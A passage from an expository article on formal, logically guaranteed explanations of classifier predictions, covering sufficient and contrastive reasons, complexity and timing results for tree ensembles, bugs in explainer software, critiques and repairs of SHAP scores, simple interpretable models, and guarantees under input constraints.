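| | 1 | 4 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | keep 1 |
| | 4 | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | keep 4 |

The first run ends with {3, 4} and the second with {1, 4}. For this instance, the program always drops feature 2 and keeps feature 4, so the result depends only on whether it tries feature 1 or feature 3 first.

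The algorithm never has to revisit a decision, because sufficiency is monotonic, so removing features from an insufficient set never makes it sufficient. In the first run, the program keeps feature 3 because {4} is insufficient. Later removals can only make that set smaller, so feature 3 will still be needed at the end.

One check per feature is therefore enough. A classifier with 64 features needs 64 checks, while testing every subset would take about 18 quintillion. With the MaxSAT method, each check may require a separate solver call for each rival class, so a classifier with 64 features and ten classes may need up to 576 calls. The number of calls grows linearly with the number of features, but a single call can take exponential time in the worst case.

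A similar algorithm finds contrastive explanations. It starts with all features free and fixes them one at a time, as long as another class remains possible. In the running example, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives {4}. If it starts with feature 4 instead, it can fix that feature because (1, 0, 0, 1), which has another class, is still possible, and it ends with {1, 3}.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason takes a longer loop, which relies on the duality between the two kinds of explanation. The program picks a smallest set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation found so far. If the set is insufficient, the program extracts another contrastive explanation from the failure and tries again. In the running example, it might pick the empty set, find {4}, pick {4}, find {1, 3}, and then pick {1, 4}, which is sufficient. No smaller set is sufficient, because it would miss one of the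 two contrastive explanations.

### Easy and hard classifiers

Marques-Silva sorts classifiers into three groups by how hard it is to find one explanation. The easy group, where this takes at most polynomial time, includes decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers.

For a decision tree, a program can check whether a set of features is sufficient without using a solver. It only has to confirm that fixing those features at the instance's values blocks every path to another class. The running example has two such paths. One requires x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so fixing either feature 1 or feature 3 blocks it. The other requires x₁, x₂ and x₄ all to be 0, and only fixing feature 4 blocks it, since the instance already has x₁ = x₂ = 0.

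In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value can never lower the class. A bank might require its model to treat income this way. To check whether the class can change, a program sets all the free features to their lowest values, then to their highest, and runs the classifier each time. If both runs give the same class, every input in between gets that class too. A naive Bayes classifier adds up one contribution from each feature, so a program can find the worst value of each free feature separately.

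Explaining random forests and boosted trees is hard in theory but manageable in practice. To decide whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a random forest's prediction, a program must solve two hard problems. It must show that no counterexample exists while all the features in the set are fixed, and that one exists if any one of them is allowed to vary.

Izza and colleagues prove this hardness by encoding an arbitrary logical formula as a forest. Suppose the formula is true when at least one of *n* conditions holds. They build one tree for each condition, which votes for class 1 when the condition holds, and add *n* − 1 trees that always vote for class 1. The forest then has 2*n* − 1 trees, so class 1 wins exactly when at least one condition holds. The forest's sufficient reasons for class 1 are the formula's prime implicants, which are known to be hard to recognize. The same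 hardness applies to boosted trees.

Such results concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that problems that are hard in this sense may still be tractable in practice. They report that solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, a related class of problems, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

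Explanations of neural networks are still hard to compute when the guarantee has to cover the whole feature space. A typical neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so 20 neurons can be on or off in about a million combinations, and a solver may have to rule out many of them. Marques-Silva reported in July 2026 that he could see no improvement in computing explanations with this guarantee since the first experiments with small networks. Research on larger networks has mostly turned to guarantees that cover only inputs near the instance.

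The difficulty also depends on the kind of explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarizes earlier results for the smallest explanations. A smallest contrastive explanation is easy to find for a decision tree but NP-hard to find for a neural network, so no known method is fast in every case. A smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard to find for a decision tree and even harder for a neural network, where the problem would probably remain hard even if every solver call were instant.

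Their own results concern explanations that preserve a prediction with at least a given probability, for which monotonicity fails. If all 16 inputs in the running example are equally likely, the probability of class 1 is 0.625 when no feature is fixed, but falls to 0.5 when x₂ is fixed at 0. The deletion algorithm may therefore stop at a set from which it cannot drop any single feature, even though a smaller subset would meet the threshold. Finding an irredundant explanation of this kind for one prediction is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

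Bassan and colleagues found that monotonicity holds again when an explanation covers the whole classifier. They average the probability of an unchanged prediction over all instances, and fixing another feature can never lower this average. In the example, fixing feature 2 raises it from about 0.53 to 0.56. A program can therefore find irredundant global explanations for decision trees in polynomial time. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, it can do this for any classifier, including a neural network, and can also find a global explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For single predictions, Bassan and colleagues prove that no such bound is possible, even under very simple assumptions. Global explanations help an auditor who wants to understand a model more than an operator who has to decide one case.

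### Measured sizes and times

Izza and colleagues tested their methods on 31 datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 11 classes, using a laptop with a dual-core processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. Five of the datasets show how the results varied for forests of 100 trees that decided by majority vote. The sizes and times are averages per prediction:

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Clauses | Size of sufficient reason | Seconds | Size of contrastive explanation | Seconds |
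|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 25,603 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Vowel | 13 | 11 | 88,696 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 2.1 | 0.87 |
| Spambase | 57 | 2 | 28,284 | 18.2 | 0.11 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| Sonar | 60 | 2 | 20,537 | 36.0 | 0.09 | 7.0 | 0.15 |
| Karhunen | 64 | 10 | 70,224 | 35.2 | 2.78 | 10.6 | 0.87 |

On 29 of the 31 datasets, a sufficient reason took less than a second to compute on average. The number of classes seems to affect computing time more than the number of features does. Reasons for Sonar, with 60 features and two classes, took less than a tenth of the time of those for Vowel, with 13 features and 11 classes. For an operator, the length of a reason is a bigger problem than the time needed to compute it. A sufficient reason for a Sonar prediction takes almost no time to compute, but it lists 36 of the 60 features.

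Explaining boosted trees took longer. With 50 trees per class, the MaxSAT method needed 3.2 seconds on average and 42 seconds at most. An older method, based on a solver that handles arithmetic directly, averaged 16.7 seconds and once needed almost 25 minutes. The MaxSAT method is fast partly because it reuses contradictions found in earlier calls, which made it 2.6 times as fast on average as a version that started afresh each time.

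Searching for the smallest explanation helps more with contrastive explanations than it did with the sufficient reasons of decision trees. In majority-vote forests, the average size fell from 3 features to 1.79, while the average time rose from 0.31 to 1.55 seconds. In weighted-vote forests, the size fell from 3.31 to 1.66 features, and the time rose from 3.5 to 18.1 seconds. The gain was smaller for boosted trees, where the ordinary explanation was already as small as possible in 83 percent of cases.

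The trees in all these ensembles were shallow, with at most six tests on any path. The encoding can grow exponentially with depth, though Izza and colleagues do not consider this a practical problem for trees of this size. But scikit-learn, the Python library they used to train their forests, sets no depth limit by default. The timings therefore don't show that the method would work for a forest trained without explanations in mind.

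### The formula and the deployed classifier

Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) describe formal explanations as "logically rigorous, given the ML model". The qualification matters because the formula used to compute them may describe a slightly different model from the one in use.

Each tree in a scikit-learn random forest gives a probability for every class, and the forest averages these probabilities instead of taking a majority vote. For the majority-vote experiments, Izza and colleagues replaced the averaging rule in the software to match their formula.

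The two rules can disagree, as a three-tree iris forest in their paper shows. For a flower with a sepal length of 5, a sepal width of 3, a petal length of 5 and a petal width of 1, each tree votes for a different species. The formula resolves the tie in favour of the species listed first, *setosa*. The averaged probabilities are about 0.33 for *setosa*, 0.36 for *versicolor* and 0.31 for *virginica*, so scikit-learn predicts *versicolor*. An explanation proved under one rule could therefore be false under the other, even though the trees are identical. Izza and colleagues have since added an encoding for scikit-learn's rule, which removes this mismatch.

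Rounding can cause a subtler problem. Computers usually store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. In the most common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A solver that uses exact numbers may therefore prove that a rival class always loses by a tiny margin, when the deployed classifier would sometimes choose it. In the example with six boosted trees, *setosa* wins by at least 0.08, far more than any rounding error. Margins can be much smaller elsewhere, and a proof about the whole feature space has to cover the smallest ones. To be safe, a program could accept a set as sufficient only if every rival loses by more than the largest possible rounding error.

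Contrastive explanations are easier to check against the real system than sufficient reasons are. Each contrastive explanation comes with a witness, and anyone can run the deployed classifier on it to see whether the class changes. To test a sufficient reason, someone can generate inputs that match it and run the classifier on them. A single different class would refute the reason, but no practical number of successes would confirm it.

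### Bugs in the explainers

*Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) states that explanations for the operators of critical systems must be provably correct. Proving the algorithm correct does not meet this standard if the program that implements it has a bug. Marques-Silva concedes that formal guarantees "only matter if the implemented explainers can be validated for bugs".

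The best-documented case concerns PyXAI, a Python library from the University of Artois in France that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present it as faithful because it works from the model itself. According to the project page, the library is for high-risk and sensitive applications, where correctness is "paramount", and a failure would mean that two instances share an explanation but receive different predictions.

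Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the PyXAI library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025). They compared its explanations with the formal definitions and counted two kinds of error separately. Some supposed sufficient reasons did not guarantee the prediction, while others guaranteed it but contained superfluous features. They checked contrastive explanations in the same way. All four also worked on the 2026 study by Izza and colleagues, which excluded PyXAI from its comparisons because it could give incorrect or redundant explanations. The four researchers develop competing software, so they have an interest in the result, but also the expertise to find such errors.

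PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, admitting one bug in random forests with two classes. When the trees split evenly, the library used the wrong tie-breaking rule, which led to some incorrect explanations. The developers fixed the bug and said that such cases did not look frequent in the tests and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees. This kind of mistake is easy to make because the tie-breaking rule determines whether a rival class needs a tie or a one-vote lead to win.

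The developers attributed most of the other discrepancies, and especially the many superfluous features, to a difference in definitions. Huang and colleagues define an explanation as a set of features fixed at the instance's values. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions that the trees test. The reply illustrates the difference with a model that approves a medication for patients who are over 5 and either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the only sufficient reason in the sense of Huang and colleagues is {age}, because every 25-year-old is approved. PyXAI gives two explanations:

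- The patient is over 5 and no older than 30.
- The patient is over 5 and unvaccinated.

The second explanation is redundant under Huang and colleagues' definition because it mentions vaccination when age alone is enough. But it also applies to an unvaccinated 60-year-old, whom "age 25" does not cover. A doctor who knows that the medication is unsafe for children could also see from either of PyXAI's explanations that the model would approve it for some children. The reply is convincing on this point, and a count of redundant explanations is little help in judging how often the library was wrong.

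It is less convincing about false contrastive explanations. The developers say that the examples Huang and colleagues published do not occur when PyXAI uses its domain theory, which is the set of rules that connect conditions (for example, anyone over 30 is also over 5). Without these rules, a solver can change the prediction by using an impossible patient who is over 30 but not over 5. The developers say that users should always include the rules, but a user who forgets can evidently get a false explanation, even though PyXAI is supposed to give correct ones.

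Independent checks can catch some of these errors. Many SAT solvers can write out a proof whenever they report that no solution exists, and a much simpler program can verify it. This check guards against bugs in the solver but not against mistakes in the formula. For example, if the formula breaks ties incorrectly, the proof will still be valid, but it will apply to a different classifier from the one being explained.

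Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) went further by certifying the explainer itself. They used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that algorithms for explaining monotonic classifiers are correct. They then extracted a working program from the proof, which avoided the risk of introducing mistakes by rewriting the algorithm by hand. The method still relies on Coq and on the assumption that the classifier is monotonic. It also covers one of the easiest families of classifiers to explain. Random forests and boosted trees are generally not monotonic, so the proof does not extend to the ensembles that PyXAI explains.

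## Feature scores and simple models as alternatives

There are two main alternatives to the formal explanations that Marques-Silva says high-stakes decisions need. One is to score features with a method such as SHAP, which works for almost any classifier and gives the operator one number per feature. The other, urged by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is to replace the complicated classifier with one simple enough for people to read.

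### Shapley values in the running example

SHAP starts from a function *g* that gives every set of features a value. For a set S, *g*(S) is the classifier's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S. The Shapley value of feature *i* is then

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |S|! (*m* − |S| − 1)! / *m*! ] × [ *g*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *g*(S) ],

where *m* is the number of features and the sum covers every set S that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the average when someone who already knows the features in S learns feature *i* as well. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

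In the running example, suppose that all 16 inputs are equally likely. Ten of them belong to class 1, so the average output is 5/8. Fixing the features at the instance's values in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 changes the average to 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so their contributions in this order are 1/8, −1/4, 0 and 1/2. Averaging each feature's contribution over all 24 orders gives scores of 1/24, −1/12, 1/8 and 7/24. The scores add up to 3/8, the difference between the instance's output of 1 and the average of 5/8.

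Feature 2 is irrelevant, since no sufficient reason contains it, but its score is twice as large as that of feature 1, which belongs to the sufficient reason {1, 4}. An operator who ranks the features by the size of their scores will put feature 2 above feature 1.

### The charge that scores mislead

Xuanxiang Huang and Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that such rankings mislead people. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they propose a minimum standard: irrelevant features should score zero, and relevant features should not. They then checked every function from four yes-or-no features to two classes, using exact Shapley values. Marques-Silva listed the results in his 2026 talk. The last column below divides his count of defects by the roughly one million combinations of a function and an instance:

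| Defect | Functions with at least one case | Share of instances, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.5% |
| An irrelevant feature outweighs a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

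The figures for functions look worse than those for instances because each function has 16 instances, and one bad instance is enough for the function to count as bad. An operator sees one instance at a time, so the last column is closer to the operator's risk. Neither column estimates the rate in practice, because real classifiers are not a random draw from all possible functions. The worst defect also occurs in larger classifiers. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva proved that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a classifier for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

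*Explainability is Not a Game* (2024) gives the example of a college that uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, from 0 to 7. The features are whether the student is in the honors program, whether the family home is urban, and whether the field of study is humanities, arts or sciences. The tree predicts 1 for every honors student. For other students, it predicts 0 unless they study arts, in which case it predicts 4 if their home is non-urban and 7 if it is urban.

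For an honors student of sciences from an urban home, honors status alone forces the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. Yet its Shapley value is 0, while the home scores 0.083 and the field of study −0.5. If the tree predicted 2 and 3 for the arts students instead of 4 and 7, honors status would score 0.278 and rank first, even though the change affects no honors student.

The zero arises because increases and decreases happen to cancel exactly over all the orders. Learning the honors status lowers the expected number of activities from about 1.42 to 1 if nothing else is known about the student. If the student is already known to be in the sciences, it raises the expected number from 0.5 to 1.

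*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes models with real-valued features and continuous outputs in which the only relevant feature also scores zero, so the problem does not depend on whole-number outputs or sudden jumps.

### The defense of scores

A natural reply is that scores and sufficient reasons serve different purposes. A sufficient reason identifies feature values that force the prediction, while a Shapley value measures how much a feature's value moves the output on average, as the other values become known. By that measure, the score of feature 2 in the running example is right. Learning that x₂ = 0 lowers the probability of class 1 from 62.5 to 50 percent, which is informative for someone who does not yet know x₄.

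Scores can also show what counted against a prediction. Here, the score for x₂ is negative because the instance belongs to class 1 despite its value for that feature. A sufficient reason cannot show this, because it lists only features that together guarantee the prediction. A doctor who follows a classifier's advice to operate may well want to know which findings pointed the other way. Scores also rank the features, which a sufficient reason doesn't do even when it has 36 of them, as in the Sonar forests.

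A further argument comes from Lundberg and Lee's theorem that, for any chosen function *g*, only the Shapley values have the three properties they require. The critics do not dispute this. In his slides, Marques-Silva asks whether the theory of Shapley values is incorrect, answers "No!" and blames the choice of *g*.

In work from 2025 quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik acknowledge the criticisms of SHAP but defend it by pointing to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues rightly answer that popularity cannot establish rigor, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that used SHAP. A discovery later confirmed by other means would be better evidence than popularity, but it would show that the scores had led researchers to something true about the subject. An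 operator trying to understand one decision needs different information.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated the reply that the two measures answer different questions. They raised the objection that the disagreement may matter little if the measures cannot be compared, and answered that irrelevant features should have no importance and relevant ones should have some. They also proved that an adversarial example, an altered input that receives a different class, never alters an irrelevant feature if it contains no unnecessary changes. This proof adds less support than it seems to, because when distance is the number of changed features, the changes in such an example are exactly a contrastive explanation, and the proof restates the definition of relevance. In the later papers, "misleading" means only that a score disagrees with relevance, and experiments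 would be needed to find out whether the scores mislead people.

The zero score in the college example is harder to defend. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, whose work SHAP builds on, promised in 2010 that the scores would reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. Yet honors status scores zero despite having a decisive effect. An operator cannot tell from that score whether the feature had no effect or large effects in opposite directions, although a defender can say that the average effect really is zero. So a score can usefully supplement a sufficient reason, but a low score does not prove that a feature did not matter.

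All of this concerns exact Shapley values, which the SHAP tool usually approximates. Marques-Silva and Huang report experiments with larger classifiers in which SHAP's rankings had almost no correlation with those based on exact values.

### Scores built on sufficient sets

The critics object only to the choice of *g*, so they can keep Shapley's formula and replace *g*. Their first attempt set *g*(S) to the share of matching inputs that get the predicted class. The scores then no longer depend on which numbers label the classes, which fixes the college example. The scores in the running example stay the same, because the output there is already 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the other.

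The full repair sets *g*(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient set and to 0 otherwise. In each order, the feature that first completes a sufficient set gets all the credit. In the running example, feature 4 gets it whenever feature 1 or feature 3 comes earlier, which happens in two thirds of the orders. Feature 1 gets it only when it comes after feature 4 and before feature 3, which happens in one sixth of the orders. Feature 2 never gets it.

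| Feature | Original score | First repair | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example: x₁ | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/6 |
| Running example: x₂ | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 |
| Running example: x₃ | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Running example: x₄ | 7/24 | 7/24 | 2/3 |
| College: honors status | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| College: home | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| College: field of study | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Létoffé and colleagues list three properties that the full repair guarantees. A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Renaming the classes does not change the scores, as long as no other class gets the predicted class's name. The method also works when the classes are not numbers.

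The repaired scores cannot be negative, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The operator therefore no longer learns which features counted against the prediction. The scores also always add up to 1, so by the theorem of Biradar and colleagues they must break one of the axioms behind the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices. They break the axiom that a feature's score depends only on the reasons that contain it. For example, feature 1 scores 1 when {1} is the only sufficient reason, but 1/2 when {2} is also a sufficient reason.

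The repaired *g* also treats a set that preserves the class for 999 of 1,000 matching inputs the same as the empty set. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva acknowledge that earlier repairs neglected insufficient sets, which can carry important information. They propose two further scores that measure how effectively each feature excludes adversarial examples. One uses Shapley's formula and the other the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that gives every set of other features the same weight. The critics have thus partly returned to the idea behind SHAP that a feature can matter without completing a guarantee.

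Computing the repaired scores takes many sufficiency checks, which are slow for complex models, so a tool called nuSHAP estimates the scores by sampling. With Létoffé and colleagues' settings, each estimate has at least a 98.5 percent chance of being within 0.0015 of the true score. For complex models, nuSHAP also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data, instead of the whole feature space. Scores that are accurate for that sample can still be inaccurate for the classifier.

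Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, letting nuSHAP use the same inputs that SHAP had sampled. They measured agreement on the top five features from 0 to 1, with most of the weight on the first three. These are the average results for five of the datasets, when SHAP ranks features by the signed score:

| Dataset | Classifier | Average agreement | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
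|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Spambase | Nearest neighbors | 0.41 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Coil2000 | Boosted trees | 0.05 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST digits | Neural network | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools. That is fair for the boosted trees and the neural network, but too strong for the decision trees, where agreement averaged 0.84 and 0.70. The comparison shows that the choice of *g* makes a large practical difference, but not which ranking is better, because the two tools are designed to measure different things.

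### Formal checks of heuristic explanations

Anchors seems a closer alternative to formal explanations than SHAP because its output is a rule. A solver can check this rule as it would a sufficient set, by searching for a counterexample. Marques-Silva and Huang, citing 2020 work by Ignatiev, note that a rule from Anchors may fail this check.

The running example shows that a rule can meet Anchors' standard and still fail. Suppose that x₄ is 0 for one input in ten, the other features are evenly split, and all four are independent. The rule "x₃ = 1" then predicts class 1 correctly 97.5 percent of the time, above the 95 percent threshold. A solver still finds a counterexample, (0, 0, 1, 0), which differs from the instance only in x₄. An operator would be wrong about this input if they read the rule as a guarantee rather than a strong tendency.

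A high failure rate in such checks would therefore show that people cannot treat anchors as guarantees. The exceptions could still be rare or even unrealistic, because the solver may use any combination of feature values.

Checking LIME or SHAP in this way requires an extra step, because they output scores for features rather than a set of features that is supposed to be sufficient. The tester has to choose a set, for instance the features with the largest scores. In the running example, features 4 and 3 have the two largest Shapley values, and {3, 4} is a sufficient reason. In the college example, the field of study and the home have the two largest values, but they aren't sufficient, because a student of sciences from an urban home who is not in the honors program gets a prediction of 0. A scoring method's failure rate therefore depends partly on how the tester turned scores into sets.

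### The case for simple models

In 2019, Rudin objected to explanations of black boxes in general. She argued that a separate explanation cannot be perfectly faithful to a complicated model, because it would then be equal to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation is wrong wherever it is unfaithful, which limits trust in both the explanation and the model. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees, and denied that this generally means sacrificing accuracy when the features are meaningful.

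Her dilemma is a serious problem for LIME, which replaces the classifier with a simpler approximation, but less of a problem for formal explanations. A sufficient reason is faithful without reproducing the whole model, because it makes a claim only about the inputs that match it. This does not answer the argument about accuracy. If a readable model predicts as well as an unreadable one, there may be no reason to deploy the unreadable one and then prove things about it.

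*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), whose senior author is Rudin, summarizes evidence that well-optimized single trees can approach the performance of tree ensembles, which are often the best models for tabular data, and that simpler trees compete with more complicated ones when outcomes are noisy. Single trees may still be less accurate than ensembles, so a bank would have to compare the two on its own data.

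Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and Yacine Izza raised a different objection. They argued that even a decision tree needs explaining, because the path an input follows may contain conditions that are unnecessary for the prediction. In the running example, the test of x₂ on the instance's path is one such condition. McTavish and colleagues accept this finding and agree that redundant conditions make trees harder to interpret.

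### Different trees, same classifier

McTavish and colleagues trace the difficulty to predictive equivalence, meaning that different trees can compute the same function. In the running example, someone could rebuild the branch for x₁ = 0 to test x₄ before x₂ without changing the class of any input. The path for the instance would shrink to x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1, with nothing redundant, but another path would now test x₁ = 0, x₄ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where the condition on x₄ is unnecessary. An operator reading the two trees would infer different reasons for the same decisions.

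Equivalent trees are common. For four datasets, McTavish and colleagues generated every tree with at most three tests per path whose score, which combines errors with a penalty for size, came close to the best possible. They then counted how many of these trees computed different functions. The figures are averages over five splits of each dataset:

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless final tests | Different functions |
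|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

For COMPAS, an average of about six different trees computed each function. Some traditional measures of feature importance depend on which of these trees the software returns. When a class depends on two features in the same way, Gini importance, a common measure, gives the feature the tree tests first half the importance of the other, so two equivalent trees can produce opposite rankings. SHAP and LIME do not have this problem because they use only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

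The remedy that McTavish and colleagues propose is to rewrite the tree as a short list of rules, using the Quine-McCluskey method, a procedure from the 1950s for simplifying logical formulas. In the running example, three rules cover class 1:

- x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1
- x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1
- x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1

No rule contains a superfluous condition, and the rules no longer show the order of the tests. For the instance, the third rule gives the sufficient reason {1, 4}. The list does not show the other reason, {3, 4}, because the first and third rules cover every input with x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1. McTavish and colleagues therefore offer a longer version, the Blake canonical form, which contains every irredundant rule. For class 1 it adds "x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1" and "x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1". These five rules are all the sufficient reasons for inputs in class 1, so Rudin's side, starting from simple models, has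 arrived at the same definition as the formal school.

The rules have a practical advantage when feature values are missing. If x₂ is unknown, an operator following the original tree can't get past the second test, even though x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1 already determine the prediction. McTavish and colleagues deleted feature values at random from the same four datasets. When each value had a 50 percent chance of being missing, the rules determined the prediction between 2.4 and 3.9 times as often as following the path did. This comparison is a useful measure of how often a path requires information that the prediction doesn't need. Where each feature costs money to obtain, as a medical scan does, the rules also lowered the average cost of reaching the same prediction.

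Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, objected to the method, not the goal. They constructed trees for which the number of irredundant rules grows exponentially. The software that McTavish and colleagues used took about 46 minutes on such a tree with 39 nodes. On one with 45 nodes, it had not finished after more than 41 hours.

Comparing two trees or explaining a prediction requires none of that work. To test equivalence, a program can take each pair of paths, one from each tree, that lead to different classes and check whether any input could follow both. If no such input exists for any pair, the trees are equivalent. On a tree with 1,203 nodes, the equivalence test took 3.7 seconds, and finding one sufficient reason took 1.7 seconds. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also proved that two classifiers are equivalent exactly when they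 have the same sufficient reasons, so rebuilding a tree without changing its predictions can change its paths but not its sufficient reasons.

They built their trees to defeat the older method, and trees with at most three tests per path pose no such difficulty. But Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a larger published tree, with 161 nodes and 20 numerical features. A person probably couldn't read a tree of that size either, and readability was the reason for choosing a tree.

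Redundancy in a very small tree matters little to the operator. A path with three conditions, one of them unnecessary, is still far easier to read than a forest's irredundant reason with 36 features. The case for formal explanations of complex classifiers is therefore strongest where no readable model is accurate enough. For images, the accurate classifier is often a neural network, the kind for which proofs over the whole feature space are hardest to obtain. For tabular data, the case is strongest when a tree ensemble clearly outperforms the best small tree, which a bank can check by training both.

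## Guarantees over possible, likely or sampled inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that cannot occur. Suppose a hospital's classifier uses a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. If the only counterexample to a shorter explanation is a pregnant man, the sufficient reason needs an extra feature to exclude that case.

The running example has the same problem. The only inputs with x₄ = 1 in class 0 are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1), and both have x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The two sufficient reasons for the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) are {1, 4} and {3, 4}, and the first feature in each is there only to exclude those two inputs. If neither input ever occurs, feature 4 alone is enough, and each reason is twice as long as necessary.

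Covering impossible inputs can still be useful, because classifiers do receive them, for instance when someone makes a typing error or a sensor breaks. It also means nobody has to decide which inputs are realistic. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, note that formal explanations leave out the distribution of inputs because it is not readily available. Researchers have nevertheless tried to narrow the guarantee by excluding impossible inputs, tolerating a few exceptions, or checking only a sample.

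### Excluding impossible inputs

A constraint is a condition that every real input satisfies. If C is the set of inputs that satisfy all the constraints, a set S of features is sufficient under the constraints when

∀x ∈ C: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(v).

This definition differs from the original only in replacing the whole feature space F with C. Suppose that in the running example x₁ = 1 never occurs with x₃ = 0. This removes four of the 16 inputs, including both counterexamples to {4}, so feature 4 alone is now sufficient. The set {1, 3} is no longer a contrastive explanation, because its only witness, (1, 0, 0, 1), is impossible.

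Cooper and Amgoud (2024) prove in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that every sufficient reason over the whole feature space contains a sufficient reason under the constraints. Excluding impossible inputs can therefore shorten a reason and never makes a longer one necessary, but redundant reasons can remain. In one of their examples, a classifier assigns class 1 to anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, her sex and her pregnancy are each a sufficient reason. The second is redundant because everyone who is pregnant is a woman, but a program that ignores this dependency will list both.

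Excluding inputs can even create reasons unrelated to how the classifier works. Suppose a classifier uses only feature 1 and assigns class 1 when its value is 0. If feature 2 can be 0 only when feature 1 is also 0, then a value of 0 for feature 2 guarantees class 1, although the classifier does not use feature 2. Cooper and Amgoud call such a reason logically correct but superfluous. Such reasons give a bank another way to hide that its classifier refuses everyone with a protected characteristic. The bank can cite a harmless feature value that occurs only among those people.

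The number of superfluous reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier returns the value of the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when about half or more of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, any ten of the first twenty form a sufficient reason. This gives 184,756 superfluous reasons, in addition to the one that describes what the classifier does, which is that the last feature is 1.

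To fix this, Cooper and Amgoud compare the reasons by coverage, the set of inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard a reason if another one applies to all the same possible inputs and to others. This leaves the patient's sex in the pregnancy example and the last feature in the example with 21 features. They also prove that finding such an explanation is computationally much harder than finding an ordinary sufficient reason.

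A guarantee proved under constraints covers only the inputs that satisfy them, so a wrong constraint can leave real cases uncovered. Some constraints are true by definition, such as the rule that anyone over 30 is also over 5, and using them excludes no real case. Others only describe what people have seen so far. For example, a bank might declare it impossible to have both a high credit band and an earlier default because no past applicant had both. No guarantee proved under that constraint would cover a later applicant who did. The solver takes the constraints as given and cannot detect the mistake, so someone who knows the subject has to confirm each one.

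The bank can reduce the risk by checking every new application against its constraints, since an application that violates one either contains a data error or shows that the constraint is false. It can also state the constraint as part of the explanation. In the running example, "Feature 4 is sufficient, provided that x₁ = 1 never occurs with x₃ = 0" is true whether or not the constraint holds.

### Tolerating exceptions

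A probabilistic explanation is a set S of features that, once fixed, preserves the prediction with at least a chosen probability δ:

Pr( κ(x) = κ(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S ) ≥ δ.

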